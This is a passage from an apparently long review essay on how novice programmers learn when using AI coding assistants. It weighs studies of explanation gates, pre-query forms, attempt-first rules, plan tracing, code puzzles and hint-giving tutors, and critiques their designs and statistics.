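The problem is clearer in individual results. One unrestricted participant, P-23, had a build score of 95% and failed the repair, which gives a debt of 95 points. Another, P-35, scored 98% and completed the repair, which gives a debt of −2 points. But P-23 may have understood everything except how the page communicates with the server, which may be nearly all that P-35 understood. The group's figure is an average of these individual debts, so it has the same problem.

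The formula also depends on how hard the repair is. P-35 needed 21 minutes and 10 seconds, so a 20-minute limit would have made P-35 fail and raised the unrestricted group's debt to at least 73.2 points, even though no one would have understood less. The formula also counts a worse program as less debt, so a tool that made people's programs worse and taught them nothing would reduce measured debt. The gated group's slightly lower build scores account for about 3 of the 41.7 points.

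A better measure would test how much of their own program each person understands. Ginac defines the debt for a whole organisation, as the share of a system's behaviour that no maintainer can explain, but proposes comparing how well the same person, without AI, diagnoses failures in code they worked out themselves and in code that changed without their involvement. For learners, a researcher could put several faults into each program, some in the parts the learner wrote and others in the parts the model wrote. The share of faults each learner could diagnose would still be an imperfect measure, but it would be specific to that learner.

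### Repair as a test of understanding

Even without the formula, it is unclear how well a repair measures understanding. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* that researchers can't observe comprehension directly and have to infer it from tasks. They had 44 students do several common tasks on eight pieces of code, and compared the results with five senior engineers' ranking of how hard the code was to understand. The time students took to say what a program would do with a given input matched the ranking best. In general, time matched the ranking better than correctness did.

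Their study rated the difficulty of code, not individual people's understanding, so it doesn't show that repair is a bad test. But a yes-or-no result discards information. One manual participant fixed the fault in under 12 minutes and P-35 took more than 21, yet both count as successes.

Sankaranarayanan answers the objection that the task measured debugging skill by arguing that the fault was in the participants' own code, which had worked shortly before, so they only had to recognise and restore something they had already built. That makes the test fairer than one with an unfamiliar program. But eight of the 26 people who wrote by hand also failed. If those eight had written the enrolment code themselves, having done so was not enough for them to find the fault. The unrestricted group's 77% failure rate is therefore better compared with the handwriting group's 31% than with zero.

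People may also recognise a missing line because they remember the code. Oertel and colleagues asked participants how they had spotted faults planted in their own programs. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in code they had written themselves, and for 34% of those they found in code they had produced with a model. Somebody can remember that a line contained `await` without being able to say what would happen if it were missing. A fault in a new program that used the same idea would better distinguish understanding from memory.

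### What the gate may have changed

The biggest problem with the experiment's causal claim is that the gate drew attention to the code that later broke. While building the program, the gated participants had to explain how a request to the server related to the update on the page, and the fault was in that relationship. For the timetable function, the explanation that passed the gate almost describes the repair, since it mentions the wait, the check and the undoing.

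Sankaranarayanan treats this as how the gate worked. On this account, the gated participants had formed a mental model of the process and recognised that part of it was missing. The unrestricted participants' logs show that they looked mainly at visible parts of the page instead of the code that fetched data. One gated participant, P-48, had intended to click "Apply" and move on, but said the gate "made me realize I didn't actually know why the state was updating".

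We would expect the same results if the gate had mainly shown people where to look. The survey answer that the gate was the only reason they knew where to look fits this possibility especially well. It overlaps with the possibility that explaining code improved participants' general understanding of their programs, because directing students to important code is part of good teaching. But if their general understanding improved, they should also be better at repairing code they never had to explain. A new experiment could test this with two faults, one in code that participants had explained and one elsewhere.

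Sankaranarayanan reports that the gated group spent about twice as long in "active thinking" as the unrestricted group, 36.3 minutes against 18.5. But this measure includes time at the gate by definition. Subtracting the median gate time of 14.2 minutes leaves roughly 22 minutes, only a few more than in the unrestricted group, though this is approximate because it subtracts a median from an average. The figures therefore show that the gate took up time, but not that it made people think more during the rest of the build.

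The study had no comparison group that waited as long as the gate took, with the new code on the screen but nothing to write. Some participants in such a group would have read the code out of boredom, and that alone might have helped them. If a delay worked nearly as well as the gate, it could be a much simpler alternative, with no explanations to grade.

The gate's guiding questions are another possible cause. A learner who wrote that the function "updates the page" might then be asked what happens if the server rejects the request. The learner would learn something from that question before explaining anything. The experiment tested explaining, feedback and further attempts together, so it can't show that a text box without feedback would have the same effect.

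The gate may also have led participants to believe that understanding mattered. Because they had to justify each piece of code, they may have read everything more carefully, including code they had already explained, much as participants in Grinschgl and colleagues' study remembered more when they expected a test. A study could measure the effect of a warning without a gate by giving one group unrestricted use of the chatbot and warning them that they would have to repair the program alone.

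Sankaranarayanan discusses a related problem, the Hawthorne effect, which is people's tendency to behave differently when they know they are being observed. All participants knew the study was monitored, but having their explanations judged may have made the gated participants more persistent. Sankaranarayanan tried to reduce this effect by making the feedback look like ordinary editor warnings. This probably helped, although the request for an explanation would still have differed from what an ordinary editor does.

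The monitoring was also needed to stop participants from using other chatbots, which many participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilots had used against the rules. Secretly using a chatbot for the repair could have biased the comparison in either direction, depending on which group did it more.

### One program, one sitting

The repair task came straight after the build, so gated participants had explained the relevant code within roughly the previous hour and a half. By the following week, their advantage might have shrunk, or grown if the others forgot more. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) includes a delayed test, although it didn't involve a gate. In that study of 55 people, those with AI did better on the programming tasks (89% against 69%) but remembered less of the content immediately afterwards (41% against 53%). The gap lasted, with scores almost unchanged after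 48 hours (39% against 52%). But two days is short compared with a course, and a gap caused by using AI may not change over time in the same way as a benefit from explaining.

Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that a two-hour session with one program captures only an acute form of epistemic debt, and that understanding may develop differently over months in real projects, but defends the controlled setting as a strength for establishing cause and effect. This is right about comparisons between groups who do the same task. But a single task can't show whether the gate helps with programs in general or with waiting for servers in particular, and a controlled setting doesn't remove the overlap between the gate's questions and the fault.

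The participants were all novices, and Sankaranarayanan suggests that experienced programmers might find a gate only a nuisance. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect, in which help that benefits beginners stops helping, or gets in the way, once people know more. Sankaranarayanan proposes a gate that requires less as a learner improves, but didn't test one. Every gated participant faced the same pass mark throughout.

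The age of the models also matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both date from 2024, and participants built the scheduler in about six main stages, stopping at the gate about once per stage. A current coding agent could write the whole program after a single request. A gate at the end would apply to much more code, and two minutes of explanation would cover a smaller share of it. The designer would have to divide the code into pieces or choose which parts to ask about, and the experiment does not show how to choose.

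### Contractors and consultants

Six people with unrestricted use repaired the program even though they had never been required to explain generated code before using it. Sankaranarayanan examined what they did differently and described two styles of use. "Contractors" give the model orders, such as to make a button blue, and rarely scroll through the code before applying it. "Consultants" ask questions, such as why the model used a particular React function or what a state update does. The six who succeeded averaged 4.2 explanation requests per session, compared with 0.4 for the 20 who failed.

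The difference is large, but participants chose their own style, and those who asked good questions may have already known more about React. Sankaranarayanan based the consultant profile on participants who had succeeded, so finding that consultants succeed isn't an independent test. There were only six consultants, so one or two unusually curious people could have raised the average a lot.

Sankaranarayanan says that VibeCheck makes contractors behave like consultants, but a consultant asks the model for an explanation and reads it, whereas a gated learner has to produce one. Research on self-explanation mostly supports producing explanations, and a learner who asks for one can just skim it. The success of six people who asked questions is therefore weak evidence for a gate.

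The paper also cites Shen and Tamkin's patterns of AI use as support, but it gives the quiz scores of people who asked only conceptual questions as 65–86%, when their average was 65%. Those participants had also chosen how to work, so their scores can't support the paper's conclusion that how people use the tool, rather than whether they have access to it, determines how much they learn.

Balepur and colleagues found a pattern that goes against the consultant account. They tested coding-agent users on the users' own programs and compared average scores by type of prompt. The six people who had asked the agent to explain the code had the lowest average, 63.5%. The 25 who had copied in the task's requirements averaged 65.4%, and the nine who had translated the requirements into programming terms averaged 74.3%. These groups had similar scores on the background quiz.

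The groups were small, and they overlapped because one person could use several kinds of prompt, so their order could easily be due to chance. A request to "explain the whole project" is also very different from asking why the model used a certain function. Still, these results make it hard to treat a high number of explanation requests as a sign of understanding. Translating a requirement into programming terms means deciding how part of the program should work, which may be why it was associated with better scores.

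Balepur and colleagues' data on reviewing changes are closer to what happens at a gate. Seven people who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 77.7% on the questions about their code, while six who let edits go through automatically averaged 61.5%. The reviewers had also done better on the background quiz (71% against 60%), so reviewing may not explain all of the difference. They still averaged less than the group with the limited chatbot, who had to write or adapt the code themselves. Reading code before accepting it may therefore help, but perhaps less than writing it.

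### Evidence from other studies

Sankaranarayanan has published the plugin, the task, the automated tests and the faulty version of the program, so other researchers can repeat the experiment. No independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. Other studies have examined how well people understand code they produced with AI, but did not require them to explain the code before using it.

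Oertel and colleagues' experiment helps check how large the problem is. Its 35 participants, who included students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short Java program by hand and another with a chatbot, and read a description of a third. The researchers then planted four faults in each of the two programs the participant had written and five in a ready-made version of the third, and participants had to find them without AI.

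| | Own code | Code written with a chatbot | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

People understood code they had produced with a chatbot less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than code they had never seen. The same people worked under all three conditions, so differences in general ability are less likely to explain this result than they would be with separate groups. The result doesn't fit Sankaranarayanan's description of unrestricted users treating their programs as an "opaque, foreign library".

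In Oertel and colleagues' study, the gap between handwritten and AI-assisted code was 8.5 percentage points, compared with 46 between the manual and unrestricted groups in Sankaranarayanan's experiment. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of faults and the other a share of people. Oertel and colleagues' participants also had easier conditions. Each program was a single method (a short block of code that does one job), and they knew it contained faults and only had to find them. Many were experienced programmers. Their chatbot was a fairly small model that consistently failed one of the tasks at the first attempt in the researchers' trials, so people had to work on its code. A complete beginner with a larger program and a better model would probably understand less of the code.

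Five participants also said they later knew where to look for faults because of mistakes they had made while programming. The gate may similarly point people to the right code. But the participants' comments suggest that a gate replaces only some of what learners miss when a model writes code for them, because someone who explains a correct solution hasn't seen how it can go wrong.

*Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026) provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. In the software project course it describes, instructors assessed each student's understanding of their code in weekly one-to-one checks. Students who wrote their code without AI understood it well throughout. Those who used AI most understood very little in the middle of the implementation phase, but understanding improved towards the end at every level of AI use.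 Some teams improved while still using AI heavily, and others while cutting back.

Unlike VibeCheck, these checks came once a week, and a person judged the answers. The course had no comparison group without the checks. Students may have improved because they expected the next check, but they had also spent several more weeks on the same project, which would help almost anyone understand it better.

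## Requiring a stated goal or question before the chatbot answers

Unlike an explanation gate, a pre-query form makes learners do some of the thinking before the model writes any code. To state a specific difficulty, they have to find it, which is often most of the work of fixing a bug. A question about one difficulty also leaves the model less to do than a request for the whole solution.

Take the averaging function after it has crashed on an empty list. Without a form, the student might paste in the code and write, "My function crashes. Fix it." With a three-box form, the same student might write:

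- Goal: "Return the average of any list, including an empty one."
- Attempt: "I add up the numbers and divide by the length. It works for 4, 6 and 8."
- Difficulty: "With an empty list I get a ZeroDivisionError, and I don't see where the zero comes from."

"Fix it" is a solution request, and the obvious reply is a corrected function. The completed form, which states the student's goal and difficulty, contains a much narrower question. The chatbot can answer that an empty list has a length of zero, and the student still has to decide what the function should return and write the missing line. Some students would see the answer while filling in the form and wouldn't need to send the question. But a student can also fill in the form without narrowing the question, by writing "finish exercise 3" as the goal and "all of it" as the difficulty.

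Sapoglu and Mohamed (2026), in *Learning, Not Just Coding*, illustrate how the wording of a message changes the reply. They sent an ordinary assistant invented messages about a loop that ran past the end of an array. The assistant answered a demand to fix the code with a complete working solution, and a question about why the loop failed with an explanation, though one built around the corrected line. No students took part, so the example provides no evidence about learning.

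### A form in a robotics course

Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?*, tested a form of this kind in a graduate course on mobile robotics at EPFL in Switzerland. Of the 143 students on the course, 58 took part for payment. The researchers randomly assigned 26 participants to use the form and 32 to use ordinary ChatGPT for two practice sessions. In a third session, everyone used ChatGPT freely.

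Students with the form first chose whether they wanted help with understanding, implementing or debugging. They then filled in boxes for that category, and the software combined their answers into one message to the model. The form did not stop the model from writing complete code, so a student who described a function well could get the whole function back.

The researchers analysed the second and third sessions. In each, students took a short test, programmed for 75 minutes and took another test. The second session covered Dijkstra's algorithm and A*, which find the shortest route through a map. The third covered particle filters, which robots use to estimate their position from noisy sensor readings.

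| Form group compared with the others | Session 2, with the form | Session 3, free use for all |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the programming tasks | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Learning | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Clear development prompts | More common (p = .036) | No significant difference (p = .196) |
| Text that students wrote themselves | More per prompt (p = .048) | No significant difference (p = .69) |

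A clear development prompt is a request for code in explicit, well-structured wording. The form seems to have made these prompts more common, but the evidence is weak. Brender and colleagues compared three types of prompt on three qualities in two sessions, and this was the only significant result among the 18 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about 60% of the time. There was no sign of an effect in the third session.

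Students averaged about five prompts in the second session, with no clear difference between the groups. However, 46% of the form group (12 students) sent three or fewer, compared with 25% of the others (8 students). Brender and colleagues interpret this as disengagement, but some of these students may have worked more out for themselves. With so few students, the difference could also be chance.

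When asked what they wanted to use in future, 60% of the form group chose only ChatGPT, 12% only the form, 20% both and 8% neither. These percentages fit 25 respondents, which would mean that three people chose only the form. Of the 40 reasons students gave for preferring ChatGPT, 14 were that the form added nothing, 11 were that ChatGPT had a better interface, and only two were about the extra work of filling in several boxes. Some students liked the form because they wrongly believed that its model had been trained on the course.

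### Why clearer prompts didn't bring higher scores

Brender and colleagues also looked for prompts that went with more learning, whichever group the student was in. They measured each student's learning as the share of the available improvement that the student achieved:

learning gain = (score after − score before) / (100% − score before)

In the third session, the average score was 44% before the programming and 55% afterwards. A student with exactly those scores would have gained 11 of a possible 56 points, a gain of about 0.2. Gains were higher among students who more often asked in order to understand something, especially when their prompts were also clear, and among students whose requests for code were clear. Together, the type and qualities of the prompts accounted for 45% of the variation in gains.

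The form encouraged clear requests for code, which were associated with learning, yet the form itself produced no learning. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different sessions. In the second session, when some students had the form, no feature of the prompts clearly predicted gains. The link appeared only in the third, when nobody had the form. The statistical model behind the link is also shaky, because it has eight terms, chosen by a stepwise search, for only 54 students. In that model, detailed prompts weakened the association between seeking understanding and learning, which goes against common advice. The tests before and after each session also had different formats, so the "gain" doesn't compare quite the same thing.

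If the link is real, understanding may lead to clear questions rather than the reverse. A student can ask a clear question about particle filters only after nearly understanding them. In that case, making a lost student fill in boxes wouldn't produce the understanding that such a question usually reflects.

Another possibility is that the form helped, but too little for this experiment to detect. With groups of 26 and 32, the researchers had an 80% chance of finding a difference in scores only if it was at least about 0.74 standard deviations, roughly the size of the loss in Shen and Tamkin's Trio experiment. A form with a few boxes is unlikely to have such a large effect. Across both groups in the second session, students typed an average of 71 characters per prompt, perhaps a dozen words, and pasted in another 457. Even if the form doubled the typing, the students who used it would have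 written only a few more sentences in 75 minutes.

The most useful explanation for anyone designing a form is that this one improved the question but still let the student ignore the answer. "Write a function that returns the unvisited neighbours of a cell" is a clear development prompt. The student who wrote it did some planning to work out that the program needs such a function, but they don't have to understand the code that comes back.

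### Structured questions in other courses

Liffiton, Savelka and colleagues (2023) gave CodeHelp, a tool for programming courses, four separate fields for a student's request: the programming language, the relevant code, the error message and the question itself. They wanted the fields to show students what a good question contains, give the model more context, and let students practise asking technical questions.

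A model also checks each question for missing information. If something important is missing, the tool asks the student to clarify but also attempts an answer. The designers included the answer because the check can be wrong and they didn't want students to get stuck in a series of clarifications. The fields are therefore closer to advice than to a requirement. In an example from *Patterns of Student Help-Seeking When Using a Large Language Model-Powered Programming Assistant* (2023), a student copied the exercise into the form, added nothing, and still got guidance on how to start. Liffiton and colleagues tried CodeHelp with 52 students for 12 weeks but had no comparison group. The tool is also designed to withhold solutions, so even a measured benefit might not have come from the fields.

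A larger experiment tested whether students can learn to write better questions without a form. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, randomly assigned students in an introductory course at the University of Toronto Mississauga to one of four lessons. The shortest was a two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor. In the longest, which took about 37 minutes, students wrote a prompt piece by piece and got automated feedback. The pieces included the student's level, the context, the specific difficulty and what the AI should not give away.

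Among the 431 students who completed the study, scores for prompt writing rose by 8 percentage points after the reminder and by 51 after the longest lesson. Six weeks later, they were still 6 and 24 points above where they had started. But these two groups averaged 67% and 71% on the final exam, the other two groups fell in between, and the differences weren't significant. This result is more informative than the one from EPFL because the groups were about four times as large. The data fit poorly with a difference of more than about eight points between any two lessons, though a difference of three or four points remains possible. Every group had some kind of lesson, so the reminder itself may have helped.

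Xiao and colleagues also found that students needed little teaching in the parts that most pre-query forms cover. Before the lesson, students already earned between 54% and 61% of the marks for stating the context and the difficulty, and they were no better at either by the end of the semester. A form with boxes for the code and the problem may mostly collect what students would have written anyway. However, participants in the test were given a description of another student's bug and wrote a prompt about it. Doing this is easier than working out what you don't understand, which some of Jin and colleagues' students found hard.

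### Writing before or after the help

In *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff*, Choi, Phung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 34 students in an online master's course in data science to receive a prompt for a written reflection before each AI-generated hint, after it, or not at all. One of the prompts before the hint had students list the steps needed to solve the problem and name the one they were stuck on, which is very close to a form that students fill out before querying a chatbot.

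Students who wrote before the hint produced better reflections but were less satisfied with the hints, and their immediate performance was no better. The hints in this trial were not based on what students had written, so some missed the point a student had just raised, which might explain the lower satisfaction. In a second trial, with 64 students, the model did use the reflections, but a detailed prompt covering the bug, its effect and a possible fix still led to better writing and lower satisfaction than a prompt covering only the bug.

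Almost everyone in the course eventually got full marks, so the researchers judged performance by how many submissions students needed and whether the next one worked. Neither measure shows what students could have done without the hints. The trial does suggest a practical reason to ask for writing before giving the hint, because so few students wrote anything afterward that the researchers left the after-hint group out of one of their analyses. Students asked beforehand could also leave the box blank, but they still wanted the hint at that point and so had more reason to write.

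### Attempting the task first

A teacher can require an attempt instead of a written question. Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Guidance and Interaction Strategies for LLM Use on Learner Performance*, tested both in a third-year database course. The 145 students did a homework assignment with a chatbot instructed not to give solutions. The researchers randomly varied whether students had to solve a problem before using the chatbot to refine their answer. Separately, they varied whether students practised drafting an opening question and thought about how it might help them.

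| | Homework score, with and without the requirement | Exam score two weeks later, with and without |
|---|---|---|
| Solving first | 56.9 and 61.4 | 55.95 and 55.00 |
| Drafting a question first | 60.5 and 57.6 | 55.47 and 55.49 |

The groups' exam scores were almost identical. Trying to solve the problem first made students less likely to start by pasting the assignment into the chatbot, but drafting a question first made them more likely to. The chatbot withheld solutions from everyone, so requiring an attempt first had less harm to prevent. Kumar and colleagues treat the classroom study as exploratory, and it covered only one assignment, a small part of a course.

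The evidence for attempting problems first is better in mathematics. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) describes another experiment by Kumar and others, in which a model's explanations improved test scores most when students had tried the problems before seeing the explanations.

An experiment by Zhi and colleagues suggests that requiring people to start a task before using a chatbot helps only when they have enough time. They had 393 participants read a set of documents and write an essay recommending a decision. They randomly gave each participant 10 or 30 minutes, with a chatbot available for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. With 30 minutes, those who started alone wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents than those who had the chatbot from the start. With 10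 minutes, those who started alone wrote worse essays. A student who begins an assignment an hour before the deadline may therefore hand in worse work under an attempt-first rule, though a worse assignment doesn't necessarily mean less learning.

Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, measured learning with an unassisted test. Their 105 students read three short texts about social media and answered questions on them. One group always had a chatbot, one never did, and the third had it only when software unlocked it. The researchers trained the software to favour access after a student struggled. On the test, the students with delayed access averaged 5.11 out of 8, compared with 4.03 for those who always had the chatbot and 5.25 for those who never did.

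Delaying access thus seems to have prevented a loss in learning without helping students learn more than they would have alone. It may have worked just by reducing use. In the delayed group, 43% of students never used the chatbot, and the average was about 2.5 requests, compared with 11 in the group with constant access. The experimenters had also strongly encouraged students to use the chatbot whenever possible, which probably made constant access more harmful than it would otherwise have been. Rotter and colleagues assigned conditions to whole sessions, of which there were only nine, so the difference is less certain than its p-value (.014) suggests.

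Trying a problem first doesn't stop programming students from handing the rest of the work to a chatbot. Most students in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) made at least two attempts before they first asked the chatbot for code. None of the chatbot users submitted a close copy of its code on their first attempt, but 65% did so at some point. Requiring an attempt first would have changed little for most of these students, because they already tried and failed on their own before delegating the rest.

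### Planning first

A plan is harder to write without thinking, particularly if the student has to test it. *A Plan-Tracing Interface for AI-Supported Algorithm Planning* (2026) describes a tool in which students write a plan in ordinary language and then trace it by writing down how each variable changes on an example input. The tool compares the plan and the trace with a teacher's version and gives feedback on each step. Students revise the plan, then write the code without AI.

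For the averaging function, a student tracing the list 4, 6, 8 would write that the total goes from 0 to 4, 10 and 18, that the count is 3, and that the result is 6. Tracing an empty list would give a total and count of 0, so the student would run into the division by zero before writing any code. But this works only if somebody thinks to try an empty list. The researchers compared planning plus tracing with planning alone, so their experiment can show what tracing adds but not whether planning first is better than asking a chatbot straight away.

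### Getting students to work between questions

A tutor can also get students to make an attempt before their next question without having them fill in a form. Barron and colleagues tried this in one of the Python courses where they had logged students' work. When a student sent a message, the system added an instruction to the model's prompt based on what the student had just done. For example, if the student hadn't edited or run any code since the last answer, the model had to take a different approach and usually end with one specific thing to try.

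The researchers used the ordinary tutor in a morning class and the modified one in an afternoon class. Morning students did no work on their code in 50.0% of the gaps between messages, compared with 20.7% for afternoon students. Afternoon students also made about twice as many edits between messages (23.7 against 11.7) and ran their code about twice as often (2.1 times against 1.0).

The researchers didn't randomly assign students to the two classes, so the afternoon students may have been more active anyway. They also completed the task more often, 43.5% against 33.3%, but that difference could easily be chance. If the modified tutor did make students more active, that would be unsurprising, since it told them to try something and the researchers counted whether they did. The researchers didn't test what students had learned. A student who typed in each suggested step and then asked for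 another would look active in these logs but might be unable to say what the program does.

### Before and after the code exists

Requiring students to state a goal or question before the chatbot answers has so far changed what they write and do more reliably than what they know. Researchers have tested this requirement and code explanations too differently to conclude that only explaining code works. Sankaranarayanan's repair test came straight after the build and involved code that the gated group had explained, while Xiao and colleagues compared exam scores six weeks after a single lesson, when almost any intervention would look weaker.

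The gate was also much stricter, since CodeHelp answered incomplete questions and Choi and colleagues' students could leave the box blank. Brender and colleagues mention no check on what students wrote in their form. No experiment here withheld the model's answer until learners had described their difficulty well enough. A form that did so might have a larger effect, but it would be hardest on the students who most need help. A student stuck at the gate can at least work through the code line by line, but one who doesn't know how to begin an exercise may have no specific difficulty to name and would need a way past the form.

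Even a strict form can't replace a gate that makes learners explain the chatbot's code, because they fill in the form before the code exists. In Sankaranarayanan's course scheduler, a participant could have stated the goal correctly ("add the course and show it on the page") without knowing that the program had to wait for the server. A form does give learners practice in breaking a problem down and deciding what to ask for, which they can leave to the model if there is only a gate. To compare the two, researchers could randomly assign learners to a form, a gate, both or neither, and then have everyone repair their program and plan a new one without AI. The gate should help more with the repair, and the form should help more with the plan.

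## Hints, guided steps and feedback as alternatives

Pre-query forms and explanation gates both make learners write, but the writing may not be what helps them. Learners also have to think when they put scrambled lines of code in order, or when they get a hint instead of a solution. If these designs work as well as explaining, a teacher could use them without a second model to grade what students write. Researchers can test this by giving similar learners the same generated code and varying what they have to do before using it.

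### Seven ways to make learners work on generated code

Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared seven such requirements in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*. In the baseline condition, learners saw the model's code with an explanation and could use it immediately.

| Technique | What the learner does before using the code |
|---|---|
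| Guided-Write-Over | Types over every line while explanations of its parts appear |
| Solve-Code-Puzzle | Puts scrambled lines in the right order and indents them correctly |
| Verify-and-Review | Finds and fixes three or four errors that the model has planted |
| Interactive-Pseudo-Code | Turns a detailed outline of the solution into code |
| Explain-before-Usage | Answers written questions about parts of the code |
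| Lead-and-Reveal | Works out the next step before each line of code appears |
| Trace-and-Predict | Steps through the running program and predicts the values of variables |

Explain-before-Usage is closest to an explanation gate, while Lead-and-Reveal makes learners think about each step before they see the code for it. The averaging function shows the difference:

```
def average(numbers):
    if len(numbers) == 0:
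        return None
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The second and third lines deal with the empty list, for which the function returns `None`, Python's way of representing "no value". In this invented example, a student using Explain-before-Usage would go through these steps:

1. The student asks for the function and sees all of the code.
2. The tool highlights the second line and asks why the function checks the length of the list.
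3. The student writes, "To see if the list is empty." A model scores the answer from 0 to 5 and comments that it leaves out the reason for the check.
4. The student tries again: "An empty list has length 0, and the last line would divide by it."
5. After three to five questions about different parts of the code, the student can use it.

If a student's third attempt at a question is wrong, the tool shows the correct answer and moves on. A student can therefore get the code without explaining any of it correctly, which wasn't possible with Sankaranarayanan's gate.

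With Lead-and-Reveal, the same student would see the function one line at a time:

1. The model writes the function, but the tool hides it.
2. The tool asks what the function should do first. The student chooses "check whether the list is empty" over "sort the list".
3. The line that checks the length appears, with an explanation of what it contributes.
4. The tool asks what should happen if the list is empty, then reveals the next line, and continues until the whole function is visible.

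The first version of Lead-and-Reveal used multiple-choice questions, so learners didn't have to put anything into their own words. In a second version, learners wrote short answers and received feedback on them.

### How the techniques compared

The first experiment had 82 participants from a university data structures course, divided into groups of 10 or 11 with similar scores on a short test. Each group used one technique, or the baseline, for four tasks involving stacks and queues, ways of storing items and retrieving them in a fixed order. Participants then wrote two similar programs from scratch without AI, with 20 minutes for each.

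| | Average unassisted score | Difference from baseline, adjusted for the earlier test | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31.5 | | |
| Lead-and-Reveal | 58.3 | 26.8 | .058 |
| Solve-Code-Puzzle | 54.1 | 22.8 | .108 |
| Trace-and-Predict | 54.1 | 21.8 | .123 |

These are the three techniques with the highest scores, and Explain-before-Usage isn't among them. A 27-point difference would be very valuable to a teacher, but the result is compatible with anything from no benefit to a gain of about 54 points. The researchers were making seven comparisons, so they required a p-value below .007, and none of the techniques came close. Even if Lead-and-Reveal really were 27 points better, an experiment would need about 40 people per group to have an 80% chance of meeting that threshold.

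The ranking of the techniques is just as uncertain. The average of a group of ten had a standard error of about 12 points, so Explain-before-Usage could have ranked outside the top three by chance. Its users' comments do suggest a weakness. Several said it made them think more deeply, but one complained that it helped them understand "just little bits" of the code instead of the whole. Answering questions about separate lines gives little practice in writing a whole program, which the test required. Sankaranarayanan's participants only had to repair a program they had already explained, which may be one reason a gate looked so much better in that experiment.

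All the techniques took longer than the baseline. Tasks averaged about 10 minutes in the baseline group, 15 with Lead-and-Reveal, and more than 17 with Solve-Code-Puzzle or Guided-Write-Over. Extra time with the code can't be the only thing that matters, because the people who typed over each line spent about as long as those who solved puzzles but did worse on the test. This fits Shen and Tamkin's finding that participants who retyped code scored no better than those who pasted it.

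Participants rated their workload on a standard questionnaire. Verify-and-Review scored higher on frustration than the baseline (73 against 47), and six of its 11 users called the planted errors confusing. Guided-Write-Over and Interactive-Pseudo-Code required more physical effort, as expected from techniques that involve a lot of typing. Ratings of mental demand didn't differ clearly between the techniques.

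Kazemitabaar and colleagues improved Lead-and-Reveal and Trace-and-Predict and tested them with 42 other students. This time, every participant used both techniques and the baseline, each for a different topic. In the new Trace-and-Predict, participants also explained parts of the code, so the technique combined tracing with Explain-before-Usage. In the unassisted test, they filled in missing lines of code.

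| | Baseline | Lead-and-Reveal | Trace-and-Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average unassisted score | 57.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| Average time on the task | 7.8 min | 14.3 min | 20.9 min |
| Average workload rating | 58.9 | 59.6 | 67.1 |
| Correlation between confidence and score | .16 | .26 | .15 |

The scores didn't differ significantly (p = .150), and Lead-and-Reveal, which had the highest average in the first experiment, now had the lowest. Participants used each technique for only one warm-up and one main task, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect. The baseline had also improved, because participants could now hover over any line to read an explanation. And participants who had answered Lead-and-Reveal's questions on one topic might have asked themselves similar questions when they used the baseline for the next.

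The researchers still call Lead-and-Reveal the most effective technique, mainly because participants who used it judged their own ability more accurately. That evidence is also weak, because a correlation of .26 is low and the study doesn't show that it is reliably higher than the baseline's .16. The reported p-value of .017 fits 84 observations, which suggests the analysis counted each of the 42 participants twice, once for each test task. With one observation per person, a correlation of .26 would have a p-value of about .10.

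Neither experiment can separate the effect of explaining from that of other kinds of thinking. The highest scorers in the first experiment explained nothing in their own words, while the highest scorers in the second traced and explained. A direct test would randomly assign learners to the multiple-choice or written version of Lead-and-Reveal, with the same questions and code.

### Hints instead of solutions

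The evidence for hints is stronger, but the largest trial was in mathematics. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned about 1,000 high-school students to practise with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutor that used the same model, or with only their textbook and notes. The tutor gave hints instead of answers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, included input from teachers. All the students then took an exam without AI.

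| Compared with students who had no AI | Plain chatbot | Hint tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam score | 17% lower | About the same |

These percentages are relative to the scores of the students without AI. If those students averaged 50 marks on the exam, the students with the plain chatbot would have averaged between 41 and 42. In practice, the students without AI must have earned less than about 44% of the marks, since a score 127% higher than theirs would otherwise exceed full marks.

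The students with the hint tutor did more than twice as well in practice as those without AI, but no better in the exam. The tutor seems to have prevented the loss in learning seen with the plain chatbot, but it had no established benefit over a textbook. A small loss could still have gone undetected. Fan therefore describes the result as "suggesting, but not establishing" that better design can reduce the harm.

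The tutor may have done better than the plain chatbot partly because teachers' input made its hints more relevant. Separating this effect from that of withholding answers would require a version that had the teachers' input but gave complete solutions.

Students could get a hint without passing an explanation check, so if the result carries over to programming, explaining isn't the only way to protect learning. Whether it does is uncertain. The closest comparison in programming is the Munich trial with a Java exercise, where neither a guiding tutor nor ordinary ChatGPT made a clear difference to what students learned. If ChatGPT did no harm in that exercise, the guiding tutor had no loss of learning to prevent.

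Programming tools can also give a hint in the form of code. When a student asks for help, CodeTailor (Hou and colleagues) scrambles the lines of a correct solution for the student to put in order. In its evaluation, students learned more this way than when they received the solution directly. Such puzzles, known as Parsons problems, were popular in programming courses long before chatbots. Earlier studies found that students finish them faster than they write or repair code, without learning less. A computer can also check them reliably, whereas a model may misjudge a written explanation. But a puzzle already contains every line the student needs, so it gives no practice in coming up with those lines, such as one that handles an empty list.

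### The companies' learning modes

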